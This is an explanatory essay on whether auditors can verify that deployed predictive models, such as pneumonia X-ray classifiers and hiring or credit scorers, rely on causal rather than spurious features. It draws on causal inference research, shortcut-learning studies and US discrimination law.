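# Can auditors verify that a deployed model relies on causal rather than spurious features?

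## What an auditor would have to establish

A predictive model is a computer program that uses known information about a case, such as a chest X-ray, to estimate something unknown, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. A model can be right for a bad reason. If most of the pneumonia patients in its training data came from one hospital, and that hospital stamps a marker on its X-rays, the model can score well by detecting the marker. A regulator might want to forbid this by requiring models to rely on causal features (features that would change the outcome if they were altered in the world) rather than spurious ones (here, features that predict the outcome only through an accidental or unstable link). Could an outside auditor check whether a company had complied?

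Auditors can only partly verify that a deployed model relies on causal rather than spurious features. They can test whether it relies on a given feature by experimenting on the model. But whether that feature is causal depends on facts about hospitals, patients and diseases, which auditors cannot establish from the model alone, even with complete access to it.

Developers train a model with an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs closely match the known answers to many past cases. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and often nobody knows what it is. A feature is any property of the input that the model could use, such as a column headed "age" or an unnamed pattern in an image. The model relies on a feature if changing that feature alone changes the output.

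Developers use a held-out test to estimate how the model will do on new cases. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes how they usually split the data into a training set, a validation set for monitoring progress, and a test set left untouched until training ends. In practice, teams use the same test set repeatedly, so information from it leaks into training and the reported score becomes less accurate. An auditor is someone outside the development team who checks the model against a standard. Some auditors can only submit inputs and look at outputs, while others also get the training data, the development records or the model's internal numbers.

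The duty to avoid spurious features breaks into three questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- Does the model rely on the feature? Experiments on the model answer this.
- Why does the feature predict the outcome in the world? This takes evidence from outside the model, such as records of how the data came about, subject knowledge, data from other places and, where possible, experiments.
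- Is that use acceptable? This takes a statement of what the model is for, and a legal or ethical judgement that no measurement supplies.

### Two hospitals

In a hypothetical dataset, 400 of hospital A's 1,000 X-rays come from patients with pneumonia, compared with 50 of hospital B's 1,000. Each hospital prints its own marker in the corner of the film. A model reads only this marker, flagging every patient from A and clearing every patient from B, regardless of what their lungs look like.

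| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Patients with pneumonia | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Cases found | 400 of 400 | 0 of 50 | 400 of 450 |
| Healthy patients cleared | 0 of 600 | 950 of 950 | 950 of 1,550 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.50 | about 0.75 |

AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The pooled figure comes from comparing every sick patient with every healthy one. In 54.5% of these pairs, the sick patient comes from A and the healthy one from B, and the model ranks them correctly. In 41.2%, both come from the same hospital, so they tie and the pair counts as half. In the remaining 4.3%, the ranking is backwards, which brings the total to 0.75. Within either hospital every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.50. The effect can be larger in real data. In *Variable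 generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues got an AUC of 0.861 on pooled X-rays from two institutions by sorting patients only by hospital.

Suppose the developer shuffles the 2,000 X-rays and holds out 400 for testing. About 200 will come from each hospital, including about 80 cases from A and 10 from B. The marker rule flags 80 of the 90 cases and clears 190 of the 310 healthy patients, so its AUC is again 0.75. The test set has the same link between marker and disease as the training set because both came from the same pool. Collecting more X-rays from A and B would only make the estimate of 0.75 more precise.

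A model that does read lungs, but poorly, with an AUC of 0.75 within each hospital and the same distribution of scores at both, also has a pooled AUC of 0.75. The pooled score therefore does not distinguish a mediocre diagnostic tool from a marker detector.

Scoring each hospital separately would expose the marker rule, as would testing at a third hospital that uses neither marker. If A and B swapped their pneumonia rates, the pooled AUC would fall to about 0.25, well below chance. But to split the results by hospital, someone must first suspect that the hospital matters, and the records must show where each X-ray came from. Developers often neither split the results this way nor test at another hospital. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* notes that evaluations usually draw the test cases from the same population sample as the training cases, and so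 estimate only internal performance.

The name for this problem, shortcut learning, comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which notes that the phenomenon is older and had other names, including "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect". The paper classifies decision rules by the tests they pass. An overfitted rule fits the training data but fails on new data of the same kind, so a held-out test catches it. A shortcut does well on new data of the same kind but fails on data that differ systematically, whereas the intended rule does well on both.

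Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcut learning with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. A simple neural network easily classified new pictures that followed this pattern, but did no better than guessing once location no longer indicated the answer. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Test scores can't distinguish these rules if the test pictures follow the same pattern. Researchers have yet to settle on one formal definition of shortcut learning, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) describes three complementary readings. The definition from Geirhos and colleagues suits an auditor because it specifies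 which test to run.

### Does the model rely on the feature?

An auditor could perhaps test whether the model relies on the marker in an afternoon. The auditor takes X-rays from Hospital A, replaces the marker with Hospital B's without changing any other pixels, and runs both versions through the model. If the scores change, the model relies on the marker. If they never change across a large and varied set of X-rays, it probably does not, at least for X-rays like those.

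An auditor has to change the model's inputs, because observing the model in use is not enough. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give a minimal example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. A model's output equals its first input, and in the records a second input always has the same value as the first. The recorded output therefore matches both inputs perfectly, and an auditor can discover that the second has no effect only by setting the two to different values.

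The same paper distinguishes the patient's real properties from the values fed into the algorithm. A patient from Hospital A is still from Hospital A if someone changes the hospital marker in the file. This kind of test requires only the causal knowledge that the algorithm's inputs cause its outputs, so the auditor doesn't need to know anything about pneumonia.

An auditor can only test features that someone has thought of. Proxies, which are features that predict because they stand in for other features, can also mislead an audit. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon that favoured men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the names of women's colleges still revealed gender. An auditor who tested only whether the tool relied on names could have passed it.

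### Why does the feature predict the outcome in the world?

Castro and colleagues define A as a direct cause of B if setting A to different values changes the likelihood of B while all else stays constant. Setting A in this way is called an intervention, and it removes the influence of whatever normally determines A, which is why drug trials assign treatment at random. A causal diagram records claims about direct causes as arrows between variables. A missing arrow is also a claim that there is no direct effect.

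Here are three hypothetical explanations for why the marker predicts pneumonia, each compatible with the 400 cases at A and the 50 at B.

- Hospital A serves a district with an outbreak. Living there raises the risk of pneumonia, and it also determines which hospital takes the X-ray: pneumonia ← district → hospital → marker. The district is a confounder, a third factor that influences both the feature and the outcome and so makes them correlate.
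- Doctors in the region send suspected pneumonia to Hospital A, which has the better lung unit: pneumonia → hospital → marker. Now the marker is a downstream effect of the disease.
- Patients catch pneumonia on the wards of Hospital A before anyone takes the X-ray: marker ← hospital → pneumonia. The marker is then a proxy for a real cause.

Repainting the marker would not make anyone ill or well in any of the three stories, so the marker is not a causal feature. The stories still have very different consequences. An outbreak ends within months, a referral policy may last for years, and infection on the wards is something the hospital should hear about today. But the marker-reading model would have the same internal values in all three, so an auditor who could see every value still could not tell which story was true.

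*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) points out that for any training dataset one can construct opposing causal accounts that fit it equally well. The standard picture is a ladder, with seeing on the lowest rung, doing on the next, and imagining what would have happened otherwise at the top. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) makes some sweeping claims for causal statistics, but it is right that data from seeing cannot in general answer questions about doing without assumptions about how the world works, and that a larger dataset or model does not change this.

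An auditor would have to distinguish experiments on the model from experiments on the world. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* calls the distinction between the causal structure of the model and that of the thing modelled ["crucial but easily overlooked"].

Showing that a model relies on a feature does not show that the feature causes the outcome. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that predicts drownings from ice-cream sales. Raising the sales figure raises the prediction, so the model relies on ice-cream sales, but ice cream does not cause drownings. The paper cites seven earlier works that make the same point.

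Cheng and colleagues also show that the inference is safe if the inputs include every relevant variable, none of them is a consequence of the outcome, the correlations in the data faithfully reflect the causal structure, and the model has learned the probabilities exactly. Under these conditions, a feature changes the model's output, on average, if and only if it is a direct cause of the outcome. In the outbreak story, a perfect model that also had each patient's district would no longer rely on the marker. When direct causes are missing from the inputs, their proxies also change the output. If a missing cause has neither a cause nor an effect among the inputs, the causal interpretation fails altogether.

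Most of these conditions are claims about the world, so an auditor cannot check them by querying the model. One of them does not hold for X-rays. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. If the label comes from a laboratory diagnosis, it could not, so the disease causes the image and the shadows on the lungs are consequences of pneumonia. Even the feature that everyone wants the model to use is therefore not causal in the strict sense, which is a problem for a duty worded in terms of causal features.

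Some methods are meant to separate causal from spurious features in a model that is already trained. *From Training to Deployment* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) presents one that replaces a feature's values with values from another environment (a site, period or population) and measures how unevenly the model's output shifts across environments. The paper proves that the separation is exact for linear models, but the proof needs at least three environments and assumes that the causal features have the same distribution in all of them while the spurious ones shift. If one hospital's patients are older, the method can classify age as spurious even when it is causal. The paper acknowledges that the signal comes from differences between the environments, not from the model's weights. An auditor therefore has to get knowledge about the world from the data and the assumptions.

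### Is that use acceptable?

Jones and colleagues describe two medical datasets with the same statistical structure. In one, age predicts Alzheimer's disease on brain scans. In the other, race predicts skin biopsy results. Both correlations are real, and which of them a model should use cannot be determined from the observational data. Age is a recognised risk factor for Alzheimer's, and forcing a model to ignore it would make the diagnoses worse. The link with race arises because some groups have less access to a dermatology clinic and so appear in the data differently. As a rough guide, Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether the link would still exist if the model were deployed in an unbiased setting. They add that answering this will probably require a medical ethicist.

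The purpose of the model matters as much as the origin of the link. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation as spurious when it runs through a feature that is not relevant to the task as intended, so a change of task can change the verdict. Its example is a classifier of land birds and water birds. If the task is to go by the bird, the background is spurious, and if the task is to go by habitat, the bird is. (The survey also warns that machine-learning papers often write "confounder" when they mean the shortcut feature itself, a habit that could cause real trouble in an audit report.)

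Whether it is legitimate to use the hospital marker also depends on the purpose. A planner forecasting how many beds each site will need next month has good reason to use it. A tool that tells a doctor whether a patient has pneumonia does not, whichever of the three explanations is true, so an auditor who has shown that the tool relies on the marker doesn't need to establish anything more. Age, postcode and income are harder to judge, because two auditors could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model had broken the rule.

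## Whether "causal" is the right standard

Taking "causal" literally and banning every feature that is not a cause of the outcome would be a poor way for a regulator to settle such disagreements. The rule would forbid some of the best features in medicine and permit some dangerous ones, and auditors could not check compliance from the model alone.

### Two worlds behind the same data

In a made-up population of 1,000 people, half have feature X. Outcome Y occurs in 400 of the 500 people with X (80%) and in 100 of the 500 without it (20%). A model trained on this data learns to output 80% for people with X and 20% for everyone else.

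In a population where half the people have X, Y might occur in 80% of those with X and 20% of those without it. If X causes the difference, giving X to everyone would raise the overall rate of Y from 50% to 80%. But a hidden factor that occurs in exactly the same people as X might cause the difference instead. Giving X to everyone would then leave the rate at 50%, because X has no effect on Y and only half the population would still have the hidden factor.

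Both worlds yield the same records and the same model, so no test of the model can tell them apart, as with the three stories about the hospital marker. A small experiment on people could distinguish them. If the auditor could give X to 100 people chosen at random, about 80 would get Y in one world and about 50 in the other.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved the general result, called the causal hierarchy theorem, that even complete knowledge of the correlations almost never determines what every intervention would do. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) says that for any causal model that fits the observations, another fits them equally well but gives different answers about interventions. The "almost" comes from the theorem itself, which *Certifying Interventional Agreement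 Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) states as holding "for almost all" causal models. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) allows no exceptions for the step from observing to intervening, stating that without assumptions, the observed data never determine the results of all interventions.

Researchers get around the theorem by ruling out some causal models in advance. For example, if a lottery decided who got X, no hidden factor could have influenced who got it, so the 80% is a causal effect. An auditor who reads in a company's file that a feature is causal should look for an assumption of this kind and the evidence for it.

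### Symptoms are not causes

The same 1,000 records are also consistent with Y causing X. Half the people have Y, and X appears in 80% of people with Y and 20% of people without it. Giving X to everyone would again leave Y at 50%.

Doctors predict a cause from its effects whenever they diagnose a disease from its signs, such as the shadow that pneumonia leaves on an X-ray. *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (2011) calls this kind of prediction "anticausal" and notes that it is everywhere in machine learning. When software reads a handwritten 7, the label is the cause and the image is the effect, because the writer's intention to write a 7 caused the marks on the page. The usual reference for the distinction between causal and anticausal prediction is *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012).

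A literal ban on non-causal features would therefore remove the fever, the cough, the blood test and the shadow, leaving the model with features like age, smoking and vaccination. These affect how likely someone is to catch pneumonia but cannot show whether this patient has it.

A rule that also allowed effects of the outcome would let in too much. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) sorted the features in a diabetes dataset by their likely causal role. Diabetes raises the risk of high blood pressure, and it encourages people to get health insurance because treatment is expensive. Both features are effects of the disease, but insurance status would be a poor predictor in a country where everyone is insured. The rule would also allow the hospital marker if it predicts pneumonia because doctors refer suspected cases to Hospital A.

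### A real cause can give dangerous advice

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This pattern was real in the records because doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra care more than made up for the extra danger. An earlier team had found the same rule in the same data and decided against using its most accurate model, a neural network, on patients because nobody could see what other such rules it contained.

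Suppose, for illustration, that on an ordinary ward pneumonia kills 15% of patients with asthma and 10% of patients without it. The hospital sends all asthmatics to intensive care, which cuts their death rate to 5%, so its records show them dying half as often as everyone else. If the hospital then uses a model trained on these records to decide who can do without intensive care, it will send the asthmatics to the ordinary ward, where 150 of every 1,000 will die instead of 50.

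Asthma passes the literal test because it leads to intensive care, which improves survival. Without asthma, the same patient would have received less care and faced a higher risk. An auditor could confirm that the model relies on asthma and that asthma affects survival, then approve a tool that causes deaths. The tool is dangerous because it changes the care that made asthma patients more likely to survive. The same feature would be harmless in a model that only forecast next month's deaths under the existing admission policy.

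One remedy would be to separate the patient's physiology from the hospital's handling of it. But *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) proves that, in its model of several sites, the health records do not determine how the outcome depends on the patient's underlying physiology at each site. An auditor who asks whether a model relies on causal features faces the same limit, and needs someone who knows how each hospital decides on treatment to supply the missing information.

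### A faulty target

In other cases the features are fine but the model predicts the wrong thing. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

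Every feature in such a model could be a genuine cause of spending, so checking the features against that outcome would miss the problem, which is the choice of outcome itself. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the algorithm as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They want audits to record who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and why each proxy represents the underlying goal. Such a record would have made it hard to pass off the choice of cost over need as a technical detail.

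### Do causal features travel better?

Supporters of a causal standard also have a practical argument that causal features should keep predicting the outcome when a model moves to a new hospital, while accidental correlations should not. Fokoué presents a theorem that any model using spurious features must do badly in some environment, while causal features suffice in all of them. But the proof wrongly assumes that a feature whose relation to the outcome never changes is "hence causal". *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon drives both the tides and the brightness of the night. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, yet brightness predicts the tides fairly well, and this relation will hold as long as the moon exists.

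Causal effects can also change from place to place. Nastl and Hardt point out that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had much less effect in California, and that social scientists regard such variation as normal.

Nastl and Hardt tested the practical argument on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset was divided into groups, so they could train models on some groups and test them on another. They used published research and expert advice to make two lists of causal features for each task. The strict list contained only features that almost certainly affect the outcome and are unlikely to be affected by it. The wider list added the arguable cases.

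In all 16 tasks, models with every available feature were the most accurate, within the margin of error, on both familiar and new groups. In seven tasks, models restricted to the strict list of causal features did little more than predict the most common answer every time. Such a model lost less accuracy on new groups than the full model only when predicting hospital deaths, and that was because it predicted the most common answer, which has little accuracy to lose. Five tasks included features that were probably effects of the outcome, and adding these to the causes improved accuracy on new groups in all five. Algorithms that try to discover causes from data usually found none, and one listed weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

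This is good evidence against assuming that a causes-only rule makes models more portable, but weaker evidence about hospital markers. The strict lists were sometimes tiny (5 of 7,491 features for hospital deaths), so the study partly measured how much performance drops when information is discarded, although the wider list of 1,445 did not beat the full set either. All 16 tasks also used tables of facts about people. A marker on an X-ray can disappear or reverse its meaning overnight, which few census columns do. Nastl and Hardt say their findings do not contradict the theory, and they doubt that datasets like theirs meet its assumptions.

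A later paper, *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026), helps to explain when each side is right. It uses a simplified model of skin cancer with two causes and two symptoms. In a new population with different skin tones, one symptom looks different and the other does not. The paper's formulas give the average squared errors below, where the size of the shift is measured in standard deviations of the random noise in each variable.

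| Features the model uses | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Causes and the stable symptom | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Everything | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

Using all the features is best until the shift reaches about 1.2, and it still beats using only causes until about 2.4. A causes-only rule has twice the error of the best stable model at every size of shift, because it excludes a perfectly reliable symptom. If the shifts in Nastl and Hardt's data were small, we would expect their result from this example.

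It is hard to know in advance which symptom is the stable one. Kostin and colleagues prove that a small number of labelled cases from the new population can be enough to choose between candidate models, as long as the models' errors on that population differ enough. If the errors are close, no algorithm can choose reliably from so few cases. They also cite earlier studies, including work on intensive care by Londschien and colleagues (2025), in which a handful of local cases substantially improved causality-based methods. A modest set of cases from the place where the tool will run may help an auditor more than a long argument about which features are causes.

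### Four meanings of "spurious"

Machine-learning researchers often call a feature spurious without meaning anything causal. Bell and Wang read 65 papers on the subject and found that the word is used for four different objections to a feature. Each objection depends on a choice that someone has to make before testing starts.

| Meaning | A feature is spurious if | Someone must first decide |
|---|---|---|
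| Relevance | it has no bearing on the task | what the task is |
| Generalizability | its link with the outcome fails on new data | which new data matter |
| Human-likeness | a person doing the task would not use it | which people, and how they do it |
| Harmfulness | using it does social or ethical harm | which harms count |

The hospital marker fails on all four criteria, which may be why it is such a popular example. Other features pass some and fail others. Online posts that mention minority groups are more often toxic because those groups attract abuse. This pattern is stable, so the feature generalizes, but a filter that uses it does harm by also flagging harmless posts that contain the word "gay". A sign of disease that no radiologist has noticed would fail on human-likeness, but detecting it might be the reason a hospital bought the software.

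Bell and Wang find gaps in each meaning. No correlation holds in every conceivable population, so saying that one "generalizes" means little until researchers name the populations, which they rarely do. Relevance can depend on which labels a dataset happens to include. One photograph in ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled images, shows a person holding up a fish. It is labelled "tench", and ImageNet has no label for "angler", so the fish counts as relevant and the person does not. A company and its auditor could both use the word "spurious" correctly about the same model and reach opposite verdicts.

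In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem outside medicine. They trained models to predict which stories, jokes and academic papers people would favour, and wanted to remove features unrelated to quality. They define a spurious feature as one that predicts the label without capturing what they mean to measure. Some of their checks are statistical, such as looking for signals from outside the text, like the time of day it was posted. But in the last step, they ask a language model whether the feature reflects the work's quality or only its circumstances.

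Under that definition, statistics alone cannot determine whether a feature is spurious, because someone must first decide what the model is supposed to measure. For example, a story posted when many readers are awake may well get more votes as a result, which would make posting time a real cause of votes. Posting time would then be a legitimate feature in a model meant to predict votes, but it would still be spurious in one meant to judge stories. Spangher and colleagues also acknowledge that controlling for such features changes what the model is predicting.

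### The case for keeping causes in view

There are still good reasons to care about causes. A stability test covers only the populations that someone has tried, while knowing the mechanism gives some reason to expect a relation to hold in others. In the theory that Nastl and Hardt set out, the causal model has the lowest worst-case error however much the features shift, provided that the data include every direct cause and the process that turns those causes into the outcome stays the same. In the skin-cancer example, its error stays at 1.00 even when the full model's error has no upper limit. A regulator who fears rare disasters more than everyday mistakes might reasonably choose the causal model even if it is less accurate in ordinary conditions.

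Whether a feature is causal matters even more when people use the model to decide whether to change that feature. Suppose Y is recovery from an illness, and a health service gives patients X because of the model's predictions. This will cure people in one of the two worlds and waste money in the other.

Catching the asthma problem also took causal knowledge. Nastl and Hardt list predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital as one of two tasks where causal methods look useful. That task requires estimating what would happen to a patient without hospital care, which nobody can do from correlations alone. All this supports requiring developers to explain why each important feature predicts the outcome, much more than it supports a rule that permits only causal features.

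### A standard that auditors could apply

A more workable standard would allow a model to rely on a feature if the feature's relation to the outcome is stable, relevant to the task, and likely to hold when the model is used as intended.

A claim of stability has to state which hospitals, scanners and years it covers. The lung shadow should stay predictive across most hospitals, but the marker stops being predictive at the first hospital that prints a different one. Stability suggests that a relation is causal, but under this duty the auditor would not have to prove causation.

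To judge relevance, an auditor needs a written statement of the tool's purpose, dated before the test results came in. If the care-management algorithm's stated purpose had been to "find the patients who most need extra care," an auditor would have seen immediately that it was predicting cost instead of need. An auditor can also use the statement to decide cases like posting time, where the same feature is acceptable for one purpose but not for another.

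Whether a feature survives deployment is the hardest of the three to check, because it depends on what people will do once they have the tool. The asthma feature fails if doctors will use the score to ration intensive care. A phrase that distinguishes good job applicants fails once other applicants learn to copy it. Auditors can ask staff how the tool would change their decisions, and compare outcomes before and after launch, but for a new tool they will have to forecast part of the answer.

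A feature can meet all three conditions and still be unfair. Age or postcode might predict loan defaults reliably, bear directly on the lender's task and continue to do both for decades, so a regulator who objects to their use needs a separate rule against it.

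## Laws that ask for more than a correlation

Discrimination law limits how lenders and employers use features such as age and postcode. But none of the main laws on credit, hiring, medical devices or AI in the United States and the European Union contains a general duty to avoid spurious features (here, features that predict an outcome without any understandable or relevant link to it). The closest thing to such a duty was one sentence in a notice to American banks, which the regulator withdrew in April 2026.

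### Credit scoring

A lender can break discrimination law in two ways. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race. Disparate impact means applying the same rule to everyone when the rule harms one group more than others and the lender cannot justify it.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. In its bulletin *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the OCC said it would accept a variable as justified if the variable was "statistically related to loan performance" and also had "an understandable relationship to an individual applicant's creditworthiness".

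Suppose a lender finds that people who apply at three in the morning default more often. That correlation would meet the first half of the test, but the lender would also have to explain what the hour has to do with repaying a loan. The share of income already spent on debt payments is easier to justify, because someone who pays most of their salary to other lenders has little left to repay a new loan.

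The test was only a safe harbour. A bank that met both halves escaped further scrutiny, but the OCC did not say that a bank failing the second half had broken the law. The test also applied only to variables with a disparate impact, so it did not cover a meaningless variable that disadvantaged no protected group. And "understandable" is a weaker requirement than "causal", since the bulletin did not call for an experiment or specify whose understanding counted.

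The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the bulletin. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC will not criticise a bank for departing from it.

Three months later, a new version of Regulation B took effect. The regulation implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending. Since 1977 it had referred to an "effects test" for disparate impact, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The regulation now states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". A neutral criterion still counts as discrimination if it is a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by protected characteristic.

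A lender therefore still breaks the rule if it picks postcodes in order to keep out Black applicants, but apparently not if its algorithm selects postcodes without being told to and nobody has looked into why. An auditor would need evidence of the lender's intent, which is more likely to be in its emails than in its model.

Regulation B lets a credit scoring system use age as a predictive factor only if the system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", and even then the system cannot count old age against an applicant. The lender also has to revalidate the system. The CFPB's official comments suggest checking the delinquency rate at each score level, or comparing recent applicants with the people on whom the lender validated the system. Either check could show that a correlation had weakened, but not why it existed.

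Courts may reject the CFPB's reading of the Act. The CFPB argues that the Act lacks the language about effects that has supported disparate-impact claims under other statutes. But it acknowledges that reports from both houses of Congress in the 1970s supported such claims, and the Supreme Court has never decided the question. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Theirs was the second such suit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

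### Hiring

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main US law against discrimination at work. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, by Scherer, King and Mrkonich, describes the three steps of a disparate-impact case under Title VII, which the Supreme Court set out in 1975. First, the claimants show that the racial makeup of the candidates a test selects differs significantly from that of the applicants. The employer can then defend the test by showing that it is job related. If the employer succeeds, the claimants can still win by showing that another method would serve the employer as well with less harm to the disadvantaged group.

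The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978, describe three ways to show that a test is valid for a job. *Incomprehensible Discrimination* (Grimmelmann and Westreich, 2017) quotes the key passages.

- Criterion validity means that people's scores go with their performance. The Guidelines accept data showing that a test is "predictive of or significantly correlated with important elements of job performance".
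- Content validity means that the test contains a representative sample of the work, such as a typing test for a typist.
- Construct validity means that the test measures a characteristic that matters for the job, such as stamina in a firefighter.

Criterion validity is the natural choice for an employer with a machine-learning model, because the algorithm has already searched the data for correlations, and it is easy to establish with enough data. The Guidelines generally require significance at the 0.05 level, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would appear no more than one time in 20 if there were no real relationship. With records on 10,000 employees, a score can meet this standard with a correlation of 0.02, which accounts for 0.04% of the variation in performance. The Guidelines provide for close review of weak correlations from large studies when the adverse impact is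 also large, but they do not require the employer to explain the correlation.

### What the federal retreat left standing

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, stopped pursuing disparate-impact charges that September. The CFPB also stopped pursuing disparate impact before its new rule took effect. It told Congress in spring 2026 that it was instead looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

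However, an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023, a Black job seeker claims that Workday's screening software helped reject him for more than 100 positions. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports that the judge ruled that Workday can count as an employer because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do themselves.

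The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so mortgage borrowers can still bring a claim that the CFPB no longer recognises under the credit law. States can go further, and New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to block that rule, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

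Employment law has faced the same tension since *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). A city threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because it feared that their large racial disparities would lead to a disparate-impact suit. A group of mostly white firefighters then sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that the ruling left doubt about whether disparate-impact law is constitutional. American discrimination law requires an employer to justify a neutral model only after someone has shown a disparity, so any duty under it to explain correlations would end if courts struck down disparate-impact law.

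### The four officers

Grimmelmann, a law professor, and Westreich, an epidemiologist, propose such a duty for employers. They wrote it as a court ruling about the police department of Zootopia, the city of animals in the Disney film. The department searched its personnel files for anything that predicted a job performance index, including officers' times over 100 metres and their favourite pop songs. The officer in charge had deleted the species column, but the model still selected almost only carnivores. Earlier intakes had matched the city's population.

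Four officers represent the training data.

| Officer | Diet | Model's score | Actual performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 100 | 50 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 150 | 100 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 100 | 150 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 150 | 200 |

The score does predict performance, with a correlation of about 0.45 across the four officers. The two who scored 150 average 150 on the index, and the two who scored 100 average 100. But the score correlates perfectly with diet, and within each diet the better officer and the worse one get the same score. With the department's original cutoff of 120, the model would hire Bert and reject Charles, who performs better. A rule based only on whether an applicant ate meat would make the same choices.

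A model could reach that result using only home addresses, since lions and tigers do not live in Little Rodentia. It could infer species from the address, and then average performance from the species. Grimmelmann and Westreich call such a model "right for the wrong reason". It has the same structure as the hospital-marker model, which also scored well on pooled data and was useless within each hospital.

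Under current law, the department would probably win, because the score correlates with a fair measure of performance and the claimants have no better model to offer. Under Grimmelmann and Westreich's proposal, once claimants had shown a disparate impact, the employer would have to show that the model's scores both correlate with job performance and explain it.

The department could identify the factors with the most weight and explain how each one relates to police work. Running speed is easy to explain because officers chase suspects, but a favourite song is harder. Among applicants otherwise like one officer, the model adds 1.8 points for preferring "Try Everything". The department might justify this with evidence that up-tempo songs motivate officers to exercise and that fitter officers catch more criminals. Grimmelmann and Westreich want an explanation to identify the "hidden and non-discriminatory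 variables" between the factor and the performance, in this case the motivation to exercise.

They are less clear about how much of this is compulsory. Their fictional court refuses to accept "an incomprehensible model as a business necessity", but it does not absolutely require a full account of the hidden variables. It also finds that criterion validity is not enough on its own. Content validity would pass because a test that samples the job leaves little room for a protected characteristic to drive the prediction, and construct validity would pass because it supplies the missing link.

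The employer bears the burden because it has the data, the algorithm and the model, and the applicants have none of them. If the employer claims trade secrecy, the court will not force it to publish the model, but the employer can then no longer cite the model's accuracy in its defense. It also doesn't matter whether the employer knew how the model worked, because a test that depended on knowledge would reward employers for not finding out.

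The duty applies only when an algorithm produced the model and the model has a disparate impact. If people designed the procedure, a court can ask them to explain it. The proposal also takes the performance index as given, so it would not have caught the healthcare algorithm that predicted cost instead of need.

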